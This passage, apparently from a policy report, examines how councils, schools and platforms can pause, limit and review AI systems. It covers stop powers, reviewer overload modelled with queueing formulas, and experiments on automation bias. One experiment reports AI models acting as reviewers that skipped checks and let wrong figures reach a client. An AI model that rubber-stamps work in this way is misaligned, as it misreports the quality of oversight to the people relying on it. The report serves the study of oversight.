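| Constraint | At Eastmere | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer data sources | The system ignores the bridge gauge | One input is bad |
| Smaller area or audience | Automatic road notices go to the town centre only | Errors cluster in one district |
| Approval of every output | Road notices wait for an officer | Errors have risen and nobody knows why |
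| Cap on volume | The system may draft ten items a day | Reviewers can't keep up |
| One feature off | Staff can't search the records by name | A single feature does the harm |
| Earlier version | The council goes back to last month's model | The fault began with an update |

Baltimore's city schools, a separate district from Baltimore County's, use weapons scanners from the company Evolv in 27 high schools, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. The district opted out of facial recognition because it did not want to put its students under surveillance. That choice did not address false alarms. About 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning, or some 4,200, trigger an alert, and nearly all of these alerts come from items such as laptops and drink containers.

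City councillors asked whether the schools had paid too much, since they don't use all of Evolv's features. A buyer who limits a system should expect that question, and a contract that prices features separately would make it easier to answer.

### Who can stop what

| Holder | What it can stop | By what means | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty operator | An output or a function | A control on the screen | Seconds or minutes |
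| Deploying body | A function or the whole system | A manager's order | Hours to months |
| Vendor | The service, for one customer or all | Remote switch-off | Minutes, once it decides |
| Regulator or court | The use or sale of a system | A legal order | Weeks to years |
| Affected community | Whatever it has a control for; otherwise, whatever others agree to stop | A veto, a vote or public protest | Minutes with a control; days or months without one |

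The speeds are approximate. The people who can act fastest usually know least about the wider pattern. For example, Eastmere's duty officer can see one bad draft but can't see that residents in another district have complained about the same fault all week.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing it halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to give that person the authority to oversee it. Requiring that person to call a manager before stopping the system would hardly serve the purpose of either article.

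Article 26 also requires the deploying body to suspend use of a high-risk system, and to tell the provider and the national authority without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This is rightly a low bar, since a council that waited for proof would go on doing harm in the meantime. But the article sets no deadline in hours, and these duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

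The American rule already applies and, unlike the European one, requires a federal agency to stop using a high-impact system that fails the minimum practices. An auditor can check this test more easily than the European one, because confirming that an assessment is missing takes less judgement than deciding whether a system puts rights at risk. Its weakness is that the agency's own chief AI officer may waive a requirement, so the agency that must stop a failing system can also excuse it.

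A vendor can often act on evidence that no single customer has. If an update made a gun detector flag umbrellas in 50 school districts, the vendor would probably notice first. But the vendor loses sales by pausing a system, and a pause could remove a service that a customer needs that night. Customers can settle part of this in the contract. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a framework for humanitarian organisations, recommends that buyers secure the right to audit a system throughout its life and after the contract ends, and that organisations keep responsibility for AI risks in-house.

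Regulators and courts can overrule all of these, but slowly. A court order can make a change last, but someone else has to respond on the first day. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act lets a national authority order companies to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within 15 working days at most, but only after evaluating the system, which can take much longer. The four students from Kenwood High School asked a court to restrict the use of Omnilert nearly 13 months after police handcuffed them.

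### Two school districts that stopped

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania switched off a weapon detector because it flagged binders and water bottles. The detector, Wi-AI, comes from CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrance measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns associated with weapons.

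Installation of an AI weapon detection system at a Pennsylvania high school began in December 2025, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. The school planned to introduce the system in late September 2026 but did not do so. On 18 November, about 11 months after installation began, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that the school had deactivated it. Neither outlet says exactly when the school switched it off or who ordered the deactivation. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, explained the decision publicly.

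CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, says Hempfield was a test site and never an operational deployment. If so, the district declined to launch a system, which is easier than stopping one that people rely on. The pilot still affected pupils, because the system kept collecting training data about them after they entered the building.

The district had a target of 95% accuracy, which, if met, could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. Holtzman said it was "not near 95%". The target made the decision easier to defend, but accuracy is a poor measure here because almost nobody brings a gun to school. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more than 99% accurate. The school needed separate limits for missed weapons and false alarms. While CurvePoint was still looking for schools to join the pilot, Smith told CBS News that the model had a false positive rate of about 4%.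 At that rate, a school with 1,500 pupils would have about 60 false alarms every morning.

Two things made it easier to stop using Wi-AI. The district gets back the money it paid for the detectors because it never fully launched the programme. Hempfield's secondary schools had also used OpenGate, a walk-through detector, for two years, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District to install weapon detection systems in elementary schools*. Pupils therefore did not lose their weapons check when the school gave up on Wi-AI.

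Pinellas County in Florida moved much faster. It began a trial of weapons detectors at two high schools on 7 April 2026. A week later the superintendent, Kevin Hendrick, told the school board that the trial would end that Friday, six weeks early. According to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program after long lines*, Hendrick said this was to avoid disrupting exams. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* instead attributes the decision to complaints from students and parents about long lines and false alarms. Both reasons may be true, since long lines could also disrupt exams.

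If the district paused the detectors because of exams, they could return unchanged afterward, but if the reason was false alarms, someone has to fix those first. The district's own review found that it needed more trained staff and had to adjust the detectors' sensitivity. Its leaders were then considering buying just two units to use at random, which would limit the system instead of fully restoring it.

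Students also told FOX 13 that the detectors were sometimes off to keep the lines moving. If so, staff at the door had been pausing the system before the superintendent did. That may have been sensible, given how many pupils were waiting outside. But pausing the detectors requires a rule on what replaces the check and a record of when they were off, or the district won't know how many pupils entered unscreened.

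### Wikipedia's volunteers

On the English-language Wikipedia, volunteers decide whether a bot, a program that edits pages automatically, may run. The bot's operator describes the task in a public request, and a group of experienced volunteers usually orders a small trial before approving it. The approval covers only that task, so a bot that fixes broken links can't start rewriting headings without new approval.

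If a Wikipedia bot goes wrong, any administrator, a volunteer whom other editors have trusted with extra powers, can block its account within seconds, just as they would block a vandal. Many bots' pages have an emergency button that opens the blocking form. The block takes effect on Wikipedia's side, so it works even if the bot's code is broken or its operator is asleep. This is the best feature of the arrangement, and a council can copy it. Eastmere's stop control should cut off the system's account rather than rely on telling the system to stop.

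Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied ORES, a machine-learning service that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits. The participants agreed that human judgement should remain the final authority. They also wanted the software to reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, and these two aims are in tension. One participant, who had created ORES, was also an author of the study but took no part in writing up the results.

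Volunteers have less direct control over features that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, adds for readers. In June 2025 the foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles for some readers of the mobile site. Editors objected strongly on a public discussion page, and within days the foundation paused the trial. The foundation's staff made the decision, but they had good reason to listen to the editors, because the encyclopedia depends on their unpaid work.

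Most communities have no such leverage and rely on public protest. Smith and colleagues describe a plan in St. Paul, Minnesota, where the county, the city and the public schools agreed, without consulting residents, to use students' data to predict which children might become delinquent. Residents raised concerns, including bias against children of colour, and the authorities dropped the plan.

### Documents and triggers for a city

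*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, proposes giving residents a formal role in decisions to pause or limit AI systems that score streets, draw up designs or otherwise shape public space. Under the proposal, a project passes through five phases. Officials may continue after each phase only if certain documents exist and none of the listed triggers for a pause has occurred.

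| Phase | Documents required | Triggers for a pause include |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Charter, risk register, record of the values at stake | The charter doesn't rule out forbidden uses |
| Design | Plans for data, evaluation, public communication and complaints | Residents have no way to challenge results |
| Building | Model and data documentation, error analysis | Error rates are unacceptable for some group or area; nobody can audit the system |
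| Pilot | Authorisation memo, public notice, logs, assessment report | Staff use it beyond its approved scope; complaints cluster |
| Maintenance | Report on how the system has changed, updated records | Its purpose has widened; its data has changed |

The triggers make a pause routine, so nobody needs courage to propose one. A city would still have to decide which error rate is unacceptable and how many complaints make a cluster. It should set these numbers before launch, before anyone has a result to defend. Eastmere, for example, might pause its summaries after three confirmed privacy complaints in a month.

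The main institution Mushkani proposes is a standing panel of 12 to 18 members. The city would choose them mostly by sampling residents for diversity and would pay them for their time. City staff would advise the panel but not vote. The panel would meet every quarter, with extra sessions for clusters of complaints and high-impact projects. Without an extra session, a complaint that arrives at a random time would wait about six and a half weeks on average, so the panel can't replace the duty officer. It is better suited to deciding whether a paused system should return and on what terms.

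The proposal is less clear about how much power the panel has. The panel should be able to block a project at the framing stage. Once the system is running, it can only recommend a suspension in most passages, and the minimum version of the scheme has no panel. Contracts fill part of the gap, because Mushkani wants each one to name the office that may pause the system, require a correction or end the arrangement. Missing or outdated documents would be enough to trigger a response under the contract.

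No city has yet taken a system through the whole cycle of buying, running, complaints and retirement under these rules. Mushkani acknowledges that the form can be completed without any change in who holds power, and that staffing, budgets and procurement law may limit what the panel can do.

An earlier design lets community organisations suspend prompts directly. *Prompt Commons* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a shared public library of prompts, the written instructions that steer a language model. Community members in Montréal wrote 443 of them, and the project expanded the set to 3,317 by paraphrasing and adding scenarios. In the strictest of three versions, organisations that represent particular groups can flag an output as harmful. The prompt that produced it is then quarantined until someone reviews it, while the rest of the library stays in use. Appeals have a target of 72 hours.

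Mushkani compared the three versions using 50 invented incidents for each. The average time to fix a harmful output was 30.5 hours where anyone could contribute with light moderation, 11.8 hours where maintainers vetted the prompts, and 5.6 hours where organisations also had the veto. The incidents were invented, so these times illustrate the design but can't show how quickly a busy disability charity would respond to a real one.

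The design also lets authors temporarily withdraw their own prompts in protest, which Mushkani calls a "prompt strike". Both city staff and residents using the service would notice the drop in quality, so a strike is less targeted than the quarantine.

### What makes the power real

The power to stop a system is of little use at 2 am if nobody knows who holds it. Los Angeles County lost time during its fires partly because its policies did not make clear who could order an evacuation. A council can avoid this confusion by giving the power to a role that someone always fills, with a deputy, and by showing that role's phone number on the screen where the system's outputs appear.

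The control also has to work, so Eastmere could pause its summary function for ten minutes each month and check that nothing goes out. It should test the flood function on a dry day, with staff ready to send a message by hand.

It can be hard to get evidence to the people who can stop a system, because someone else often holds it. In Baltimore County, false alarms looked rare from any single school, and only the central office could see that the problem justified limiting the system. In the Tumbler Ridge case, some of the reviewers who read the chats wanted to call the police, but the decision was up to their company's leaders. Whoever can stop a system should therefore receive the logs, complaints and reviewers' objections directly, rather than a summary from the team that runs it. NIST advises organisations to set thresholds for bypassing or switching off a system and to review them regularly.

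People also need to know that they won't be penalized for pausing or limiting a system. Poland's job advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm, but some of their managers discouraged it. A simple protection is to judge a pause by what the person knew at the time. If an officer stops the road notices because three in a row name the wrong street, she acted well, even if an engineer later finds that the other notices were fine.

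Restarting needs a stricter rule than stopping, because the person who wants the service back may be under pressure to ignore the problem that caused the stop. NIST recommends preserving the evidence, investigating the root cause and setting criteria for returning an updated component to use. Eastmere could let any duty officer stop a function, but require a second person, who has read the investigation, to restart it.

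Flood alerts need an exception. If an officer pauses them and forgets to restore them, the next flood will arrive without a warning. The system should call the emergency manager as soon as flood alerts are paused, and again every hour until someone restores them or confirms that staff are watching the river. If the river is rising, the manager should also be able to restart the alerts alone, but an officer would then have to approve each one.

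### The case against easy pauses

Opponents of a broad power to pause point out that stopping a system can hurt the people who depend on it. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs a day. The 90 correct ones do 1 unit of good each, and the 10 wrong ones do 5 units of harm each. The system does 90 units of good and 50 of harm a day, so pausing it without a replacement leaves the public worse off.

A fallback changes the result. Let G be the daily good the system does, L the daily harm and s the share of the good that a fallback can still deliver. Pausing is better if

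L > (1 − s)·G

With G = 90 and L = 50, a pause is worthwhile if the fallback delivers more than about 44% of the good. Staff who write the most important notices by hand might well manage that. These numbers are invented, and the fallback will also make mistakes, but the rule shows why a council should pay for a fallback before it needs one. Without one, s is 0, and a pause is worthwhile only if the system does more harm than good. The totals also don't show who bears the harm, such as the family on Ferry Lane. A council may reasonably pause a service that helps thousands of people a little but seriously endangers a few.

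The other worry is that a vocal minority will use the power to impose its preferences. If 30 organisations have a veto and each independently has a 2% chance in any month of flagging something without good reason, the chance that at least one does so is 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). Mushkani's pilot suggests a subtler problem. On contested planning questions, a model gave neutral or compromise answers 24% of the time with one author's prompt and about half the time with prompts from the shared library. The neutral answers may be fairer, but a city deciding where to put a bus lane needs a firm answer. Mushkani suggests a labelled mode that allows firmer answers for urgent tasks.

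Wikipedia's summaries illustrate this worry. The editors who objected were a tiny fraction of the site's readers, and the readers who might have liked a short summary had no say. The editors could reply that they would have had to answer for errors in text they had not written, and that the foundation should have consulted them earlier. That seems a fair complaint about how the foundation planned the trial, but a weaker reason to stop a two-week test that would have produced some evidence about what readers wanted.

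Mushkani's safeguards against capture include quotas for different groups and neighbourhoods, rotating seats, conflict-of-interest rules and public logs. These should help, though a well-organised group can learn to work within quotas. Checking a complaint against the records tests it more directly. In Pinellas County, few parents spoke up, but the district's own review confirmed that the lines were long and the sensitivity needed adjusting.

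Limiting what a single objection can do also makes capture less attractive. One organisation's flag could stop one output or prompt for 72 hours, but the stop would then lapse unless a reviewer or a second organisation supported it. Only the panel or the council could stop a whole function for longer, and they would have to publish their reasons. Flood alerts should be exempt from this veto, because people could die during three days without them. Residents who think the alerts are faulty should have the emergency manager's number instead.

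## Reviewer capacity: what happens when the queue grows

A pause is a remedy for a system that has gone wrong. A system can also work as planned and still leave its reviewers behind, because software writes drafts much faster than people can check them. If a service produces V outputs a day, each output needs L minutes of review, and the reviewers have C minutes between them, they can review everything properly only if

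V × L ≤ C

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, bases a theory of overloaded review on this limit, mainly with patent offices, courts and scientific journals in mind. It applies just as well to a council. Suppose Eastmere's system writes 300 drafts a day and each takes six minutes to check. Checking them all takes 30 hours, but four reviewers with six hours each have only 24. They can cut the time per draft to 4.8 minutes, or keep to six minutes and let 60 drafts a day pile up. After a five-day week, the backlog is 300 drafts, a full day's output. Capacity can also shrink, as it probably did at Citizen after the layoffs.

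Reviewer overload is easy to miss in the records. Suppose 30 of 300 drafts are wrong. Reviewers with enough time might catch 24 of them, while hurried reviewers might catch only 15. The log would then list fewer errors, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the AI had improved.

### Why queues jam before capacity is reached

A fifth reviewer would give Eastmere exactly the 30 hours it needs, but the queue would still grow because drafts don't arrive evenly. If one reviewer handles an average of ten items an hour and items arrive at random, the average time from an item's arrival to its clearance, including the review, is 1/(10 − arrivals per hour) hours.

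| Arrivals per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

A reviewer can't save idle time for later. If nothing arrives between 9:00 and 9:20, she can't use those 20 minutes on the six drafts that arrive together at 10:00. The busier she is on average, the less free time she has to catch up.

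The table is a special case of a standard result that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to AI-assisted work. The average wait before review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, m is the average handling time and c² measures how much handling times vary. The table assumes a lot of variation, with c² equal to 1. At eight arrivals an hour the wait is therefore 4 × 1 × 6 = 24 minutes, and the review adds six more. If every item took exactly six minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait would halve to 12 minutes. A few very slow items thus delay everything behind them, even if the average item is quick.

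These figures are long-run averages that assume a reviewer works around the clock, so a council should treat them as a rough guide. They still suggest that Eastmere needs six reviewers for its 300 drafts, with each reviewer busy about 83% of the time.

### What a surge does

Suppose a reviewer can handle ten items an hour and normally receives eight. If a storm brings 20 an hour for three hours, her backlog reaches 30, and the last item to arrive waits about three hours. After the storm, the backlog shrinks by only two items an hour, so she needs another 15 hours to clear it. If she normally received five an hour, she would need six. How quickly a service recovers depends largely on how much spare capacity it had beforehand. Budget cuts often remove that capacity first because on an ordinary day it looks like idle staff.

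Bartolucci and Vivo observe that busy periods often bring the hardest and riskiest cases. Kerr County's two dispatchers, for example, had to send the flood alert during a surge of emergency calls.

### What gives way

The best evidence on what reviewers do with less time comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they are promoted to a higher pay grade. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at a junior grade and 23.4 at a senior one. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. As the allotted time roughly halved, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier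 inventions and raised fewer obviousness objections, which take the most work to argue.

Patent examiners grant more applications when they have less time because the law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who can't set out a reason to reject an application has to grant it, so running out of time works much like a rule that releases an item when its review times out.

The design is strong, since it compares each examiner before and after promotion and the office assigns most applications at random. The most senior promotions also let examiners sign off alone, which could explain part of the rise at those grades. It can't explain the rise at the lower grades, where only the time changed. The evidence that the extra patents were weak is less direct. Owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests low quality but doesn't prove the patents were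 invalid.

A reviewer can also keep her time per item and check fewer items. Bartolucci and Vivo model someone who glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it is wrong, and examines it only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold is θ/(κK), where K is the harm from a missed error, κ is how fast checking finds errors, and θ is the harm a minute's review does by delaying everything waiting behind it. A longer queue raises θ and so raises the threshold. In one of their numerical examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to about 33% when risky drafts become more common. A draft with a 25% chance of being wrong would be checked in the quiet period but not in the busy one. This is a calculation, not an observation of real reviewers, but it shows that conscientious people can end up skipping checks for a good reason, in addition to any they miss through loss of attention.

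Sampling, where reviewers check a random share of outputs, is a more open way to reduce review work than hurrying. Whether it catches more errors depends on how reviewers use their time. Suppose a six-minute check catches 80% of errors, and each minute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, as Bartolucci and Vivo assume. Four reviewers who give each of 300 drafts 4.8 minutes would catch about 72% of errors, while the same time spent on full checks of 240 randomly chosen drafts would catch 64%. But if a six-minute check still catches 80% and its first three minutes go on opening records, before the reviewer can find anything, hurrying catches only 62%. A council should time a few reviews before it chooses. If it chooses sampling, it also has to stop telling residents that a person checks everything.

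### A queue at the school door

Staff at Baltimore's city schools have little time to review each weapons alert because pupils arrive at about the same time. CBS News reports that the schools' Evolv scanners currently raise about 4,200 alerts each morning. WCBM, a local radio station, attributes that figure to a pilot and adds that the district has 53 scanners. If the figure still holds, each scanner produces about 79 alerts a morning. If pupils arrive over 40 minutes, one member of staff at each scanner has about 30 seconds per alert, including the bag search.

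In an earlier trial at six schools, the scanners produced over 17,500 alerts in some 73,000 scans, and staff found ten weapons, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools*. That is about 0.06% of alerts, or one in 1,750, not the 1% given in the article. School officials told the city council that the scanners found no weapons in the last full school year and one BB gun in the current one. They think the scanners deter pupils from bringing weapons, which may partly explain the low numbers.

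Thorough searches need a lot of people. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the local school district in Kentucky planned to put three staff at every checkpoint: one to watch the video feed, one to search pupils, and one to pass laptops and similar devices around the scanner because they set it off. At that rate, Baltimore's 53 scanners would need 159 people every morning. A district without enough staff has to let a long line form outside, rush pupils through or, as students reported in Pinellas County, sometimes leave the detectors off.

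### When the queue belongs to someone else

Some organisations stop reviewing a whole category of work. SocArXiv, an open archive of social science papers, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the reasons included pressure on moderators and the need for time to write a policy. The computer science section of arXiv, a much larger archive, now takes survey and position papers only after a journal or conference has reviewed them, and The Decoder reports that it may extend this rule to other fields. Both rules shut out some good papers, but because they are public, authors know to submit elsewhere, which they wouldn't if moderators had quietly stopped reading.

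Passing on the work is worse when the recipients can't refuse it. American law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they find, and police units have to follow up the reports. Officers testifying in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta said that most alerts from the company's platforms lack essential evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. Investigators blame Meta's AI for the volume of reports, which they say takes resources from real cases. The testimony was given in a case against the company, but platforms clearly have an incentive to over-report. A platform may be held responsible for failing to report an image, but it doesn't pay for the time officers spend on unusable reports.

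### Caps, priorities and more hours

Reid and colleagues propose that an organisation set a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer for each risk tier and period. Above that load, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or get more reviewers. They also suggest tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each item, and how often reviewers reject or escalate. Naito suggests plotting errors that came to light later against each day's workload, and setting the limit safely below the point where errors begin to rise.

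If Eastmere wanted its four reviewers to be busy 80% of the time, it would have to cap its system at 192 drafts a day instead of 300. The cap would protect the quality of review, but the city would lose 108 drafts a day, including some that residents would have wanted. The cap should never apply to flood alerts, because a warning can't wait until tomorrow if library notices have used up today's review hours. The city needs a separate officer for flood alerts, and that officer's time shouldn't count towards the cap.

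A priority queue speeds up urgent items with surprisingly little delay to the rest. If two of the 9.5 items an hour that the reviewer in the earlier example receives are urgent, and she drops whatever she is doing when one arrives, urgent items clear in 7.5 minutes on average instead of two hours, and the rest take two and a half hours. The gain disappears if everyone marks their work as urgent. With eight urgent items an hour, those take 30 minutes and the rest take ten hours.

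Setting priorities also requires knowing which items matter. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* found that police struggle with this. Two reports may each describe one person uploading one image, and only an investigation reveals that one leads nowhere and the other leads to a child who is still being abused. The centre considers this a deeper problem than the number of reports.

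Cutting the number of outputs is often the easiest remedy. Reducing arrivals from 9.5 to 8 an hour, a cut of 16%, shortens the average time to clearance by three quarters. Eastmere might achieve this by sending one road notice for each closure instead of one for each street. Raising the threshold for an alert would also reduce arrivals, but it will cause misses.

Adding reviewer time can pay for itself. In a later article, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling patent examiners' time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The Hamilton Project (2023) published a plan by the same two researchers that pairs longer examinations with limits on repeat applications, so that these don't use up the added time.

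Naito objects to relying on new staff because they arrive at a steady rate while AI output can compound. If the load grows by 30% a year, reviewers working at half capacity today will reach their limit in 2.6 years, and doubling their number adds another 2.6 years. The objection holds for an office that has to take whatever the public sends. A council decides how much its own system writes, so compounding is less of a risk for it.

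Having AI do the work and a person check it can lengthen a queue even when it saves time on average. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With an AI draft, a person spends half an hour checking, but she misses an error in 15% of the drafts and later spends about two hours and 20 minutes repairing each one. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes. When nine arrive every ten hours, it falls from about five hours to three. AI help is therefore most useful to a team that is already close to its limit, provided that managers count the time spent on repairs.

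### Limiting the flow instead of judging each item

Naito proposes limiting what enters the queue without checking whether any item is correct, because an AI screener would make errors and a human screener would use up the hours that the limit is meant to protect. Each submitter proves their identity and gets an allowance for the period. A program counts features such as pages, patent claims and references, divides each count by the typical figure from before AI writing became common, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results to get a score. If all other counts are at or below typical, a document with three counts at twice the typical figure scores 8, and one with ten times the typical number of pages scores 10.

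Documents within the allowance and below a set score go straight to the reviewers, who work a fixed number of hours. For each other document, the sender must spend some verified personal time, so that nobody can buy or automate their way past the limit. To show that such a requirement is possible, Naito describes supervised waiting at an office for two hours or more per document, but advises against adopting it in that form.

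No institution has tried the whole design. In Naito's simulation, it delayed overload in 91% of runs, by a median of three years, compared with adding reviewers alone. These results depend on ranges that Naito assumed, and the advantage disappears in most runs if submitters learn to beat the score within about six years. Even with the design, half the demand in the median run exceeded capacity by the tenth year. Naito presents the design as a way to gain time. Its most robust part is the simple limit on submissions per person, which arXiv introduced in 2026 at two a month.

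Naito argues that better AI won't remove the need for human review, even if it makes fewer errors or can check itself. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals still rise by half. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on applications tripling. Naito also argues that a person would have to verify any AI checker, which would leave people with as much work as before. That seems too strong. People can test a checker on a sample, which takes far fewer hours than reading everything, and at EnviStor an auditing agent did catch errors that the preparing agent had missed.

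Fairness is a harder problem, because any requirement to spend time weighs most on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office, while a rich company can pay people to wait. Naito answers that an overloaded office already rations its attention through delay and cursory reading, and that stated rules can at least be challenged. This argument is persuasive for patents but much weaker for courts, as Naito accepts, and for a resident appealing against the loss of a benefit.

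People adapt to whatever a reviewing office counts. After the European Patent Office began charging more for long lists of claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The US patent office adopted a cap on claims in 2007 and rescinded it in 2009 after a court challenge.

Limiting the number of abuse reports would be dangerous, since a report over the limit might be about a child in danger. Police could instead ask platforms to include certain items, such as the image and an account identifier, and put reports without them in a separate queue. Software can check whether a field is empty without judging its contents. A genuine report with a missing field would wait longer, so someone would still have to read the second queue.

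Eastmere can limit where its system's output goes, though it doesn't have a crowd of submitters to limit. As at EnviStor, the part that writes drafts would be unable to publish them, and unreviewed drafts could reach only an internal staff page. When reviewers fall behind, drafts would pile up where residents can't see them, and nobody would have to judge each one to keep it there. Useful notices will be late on busy days. A hurried employee may also paste an unreviewed draft into an email to a resident, so every draft on the page should be clearly marked as unreviewed.

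## What reviewers catch, and how to test it

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong draft, because people check a machine's work differently from their own. Recent experiments have measured how often this happens and what makes it worse. An organisation can run similar tests on its own reviewers.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, can cause two kinds of error. Eastmere's officer makes an error of commission if she sends a flood alert that the bridge camera contradicts, and an error of omission if she overlooks a rising river because the system drafted no alert.

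The bias often grows out of reasonable trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. A real product might be wrong less often, but most reviewers will get a bad suggestion after a run of good ones.

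According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to AI when its output is hard to check, and the AI's explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Reviewers can lose vigilance even without machine advice, because people get used to not finding something rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When one image in ten was cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells. The effect pushes reviewers towards whichever answer is usually right. They will tend to dismiss a real gun alert if nearly all the alerts they check are false, and to approve a bad news summary if the system usually writes good ones.

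Rubber-stamping means approving without forming a judgement. Screen design can cause it, and the University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of a screen where approval takes one click but rejection needs several steps or a written reason. A mistaken belief about the error rate can also cause it, which *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested with AI models as the reviewers. When the prompt gave the drafter's error rate as 3% but the true rate was 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When the prompt gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. People may behave differently from models, but a human reviewer whose manager describes the system as 97% accurate has the same reason to stop checking.

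### Professionals with a biased adviser

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on human oversight, run by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

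The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI, a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality in its grades, or a "fair" AI that ignored both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, but did not do so very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

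That weak influence still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI, which also led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias in their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, because the professionals overrode the AI so often. But the professionals did so partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides did not remove the AI's bias.

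The researchers had told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but this result suggests that awareness alone does little. However, nobody asked the professionals to look for discrimination or paid them to avoid it. They earned more by picking the better performers, and following either AI throughout would have paid most of them significantly more than their own choices. The experiment is therefore better evidence about organisations that count ordinary decision-making as oversight than about reviewers whose job is to find bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

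In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, people picked three of five candidates to interview and largely mirrored the bias of simulated AI advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants may have used the advice as a tie-breaker. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, a modest gain for little effort.

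### A ten-second countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 pathology experts, most of them with over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. But the estimates also help determine whether a sample is suitable for a common kind of DNA sequencing, which requires at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold, which corrected an error 29 times and created one 38 times.

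Those 38 cases make up the 7% automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report. The rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 cases each, but the mistakes were larger with it, averaging 28 points instead of 19. The experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure. They gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. With the countdown, an expert who would have estimated 20% alone and sees an AI estimate of 60% therefore ends up near 40%, which is on the wrong side of the cutoff if the first estimate was right.

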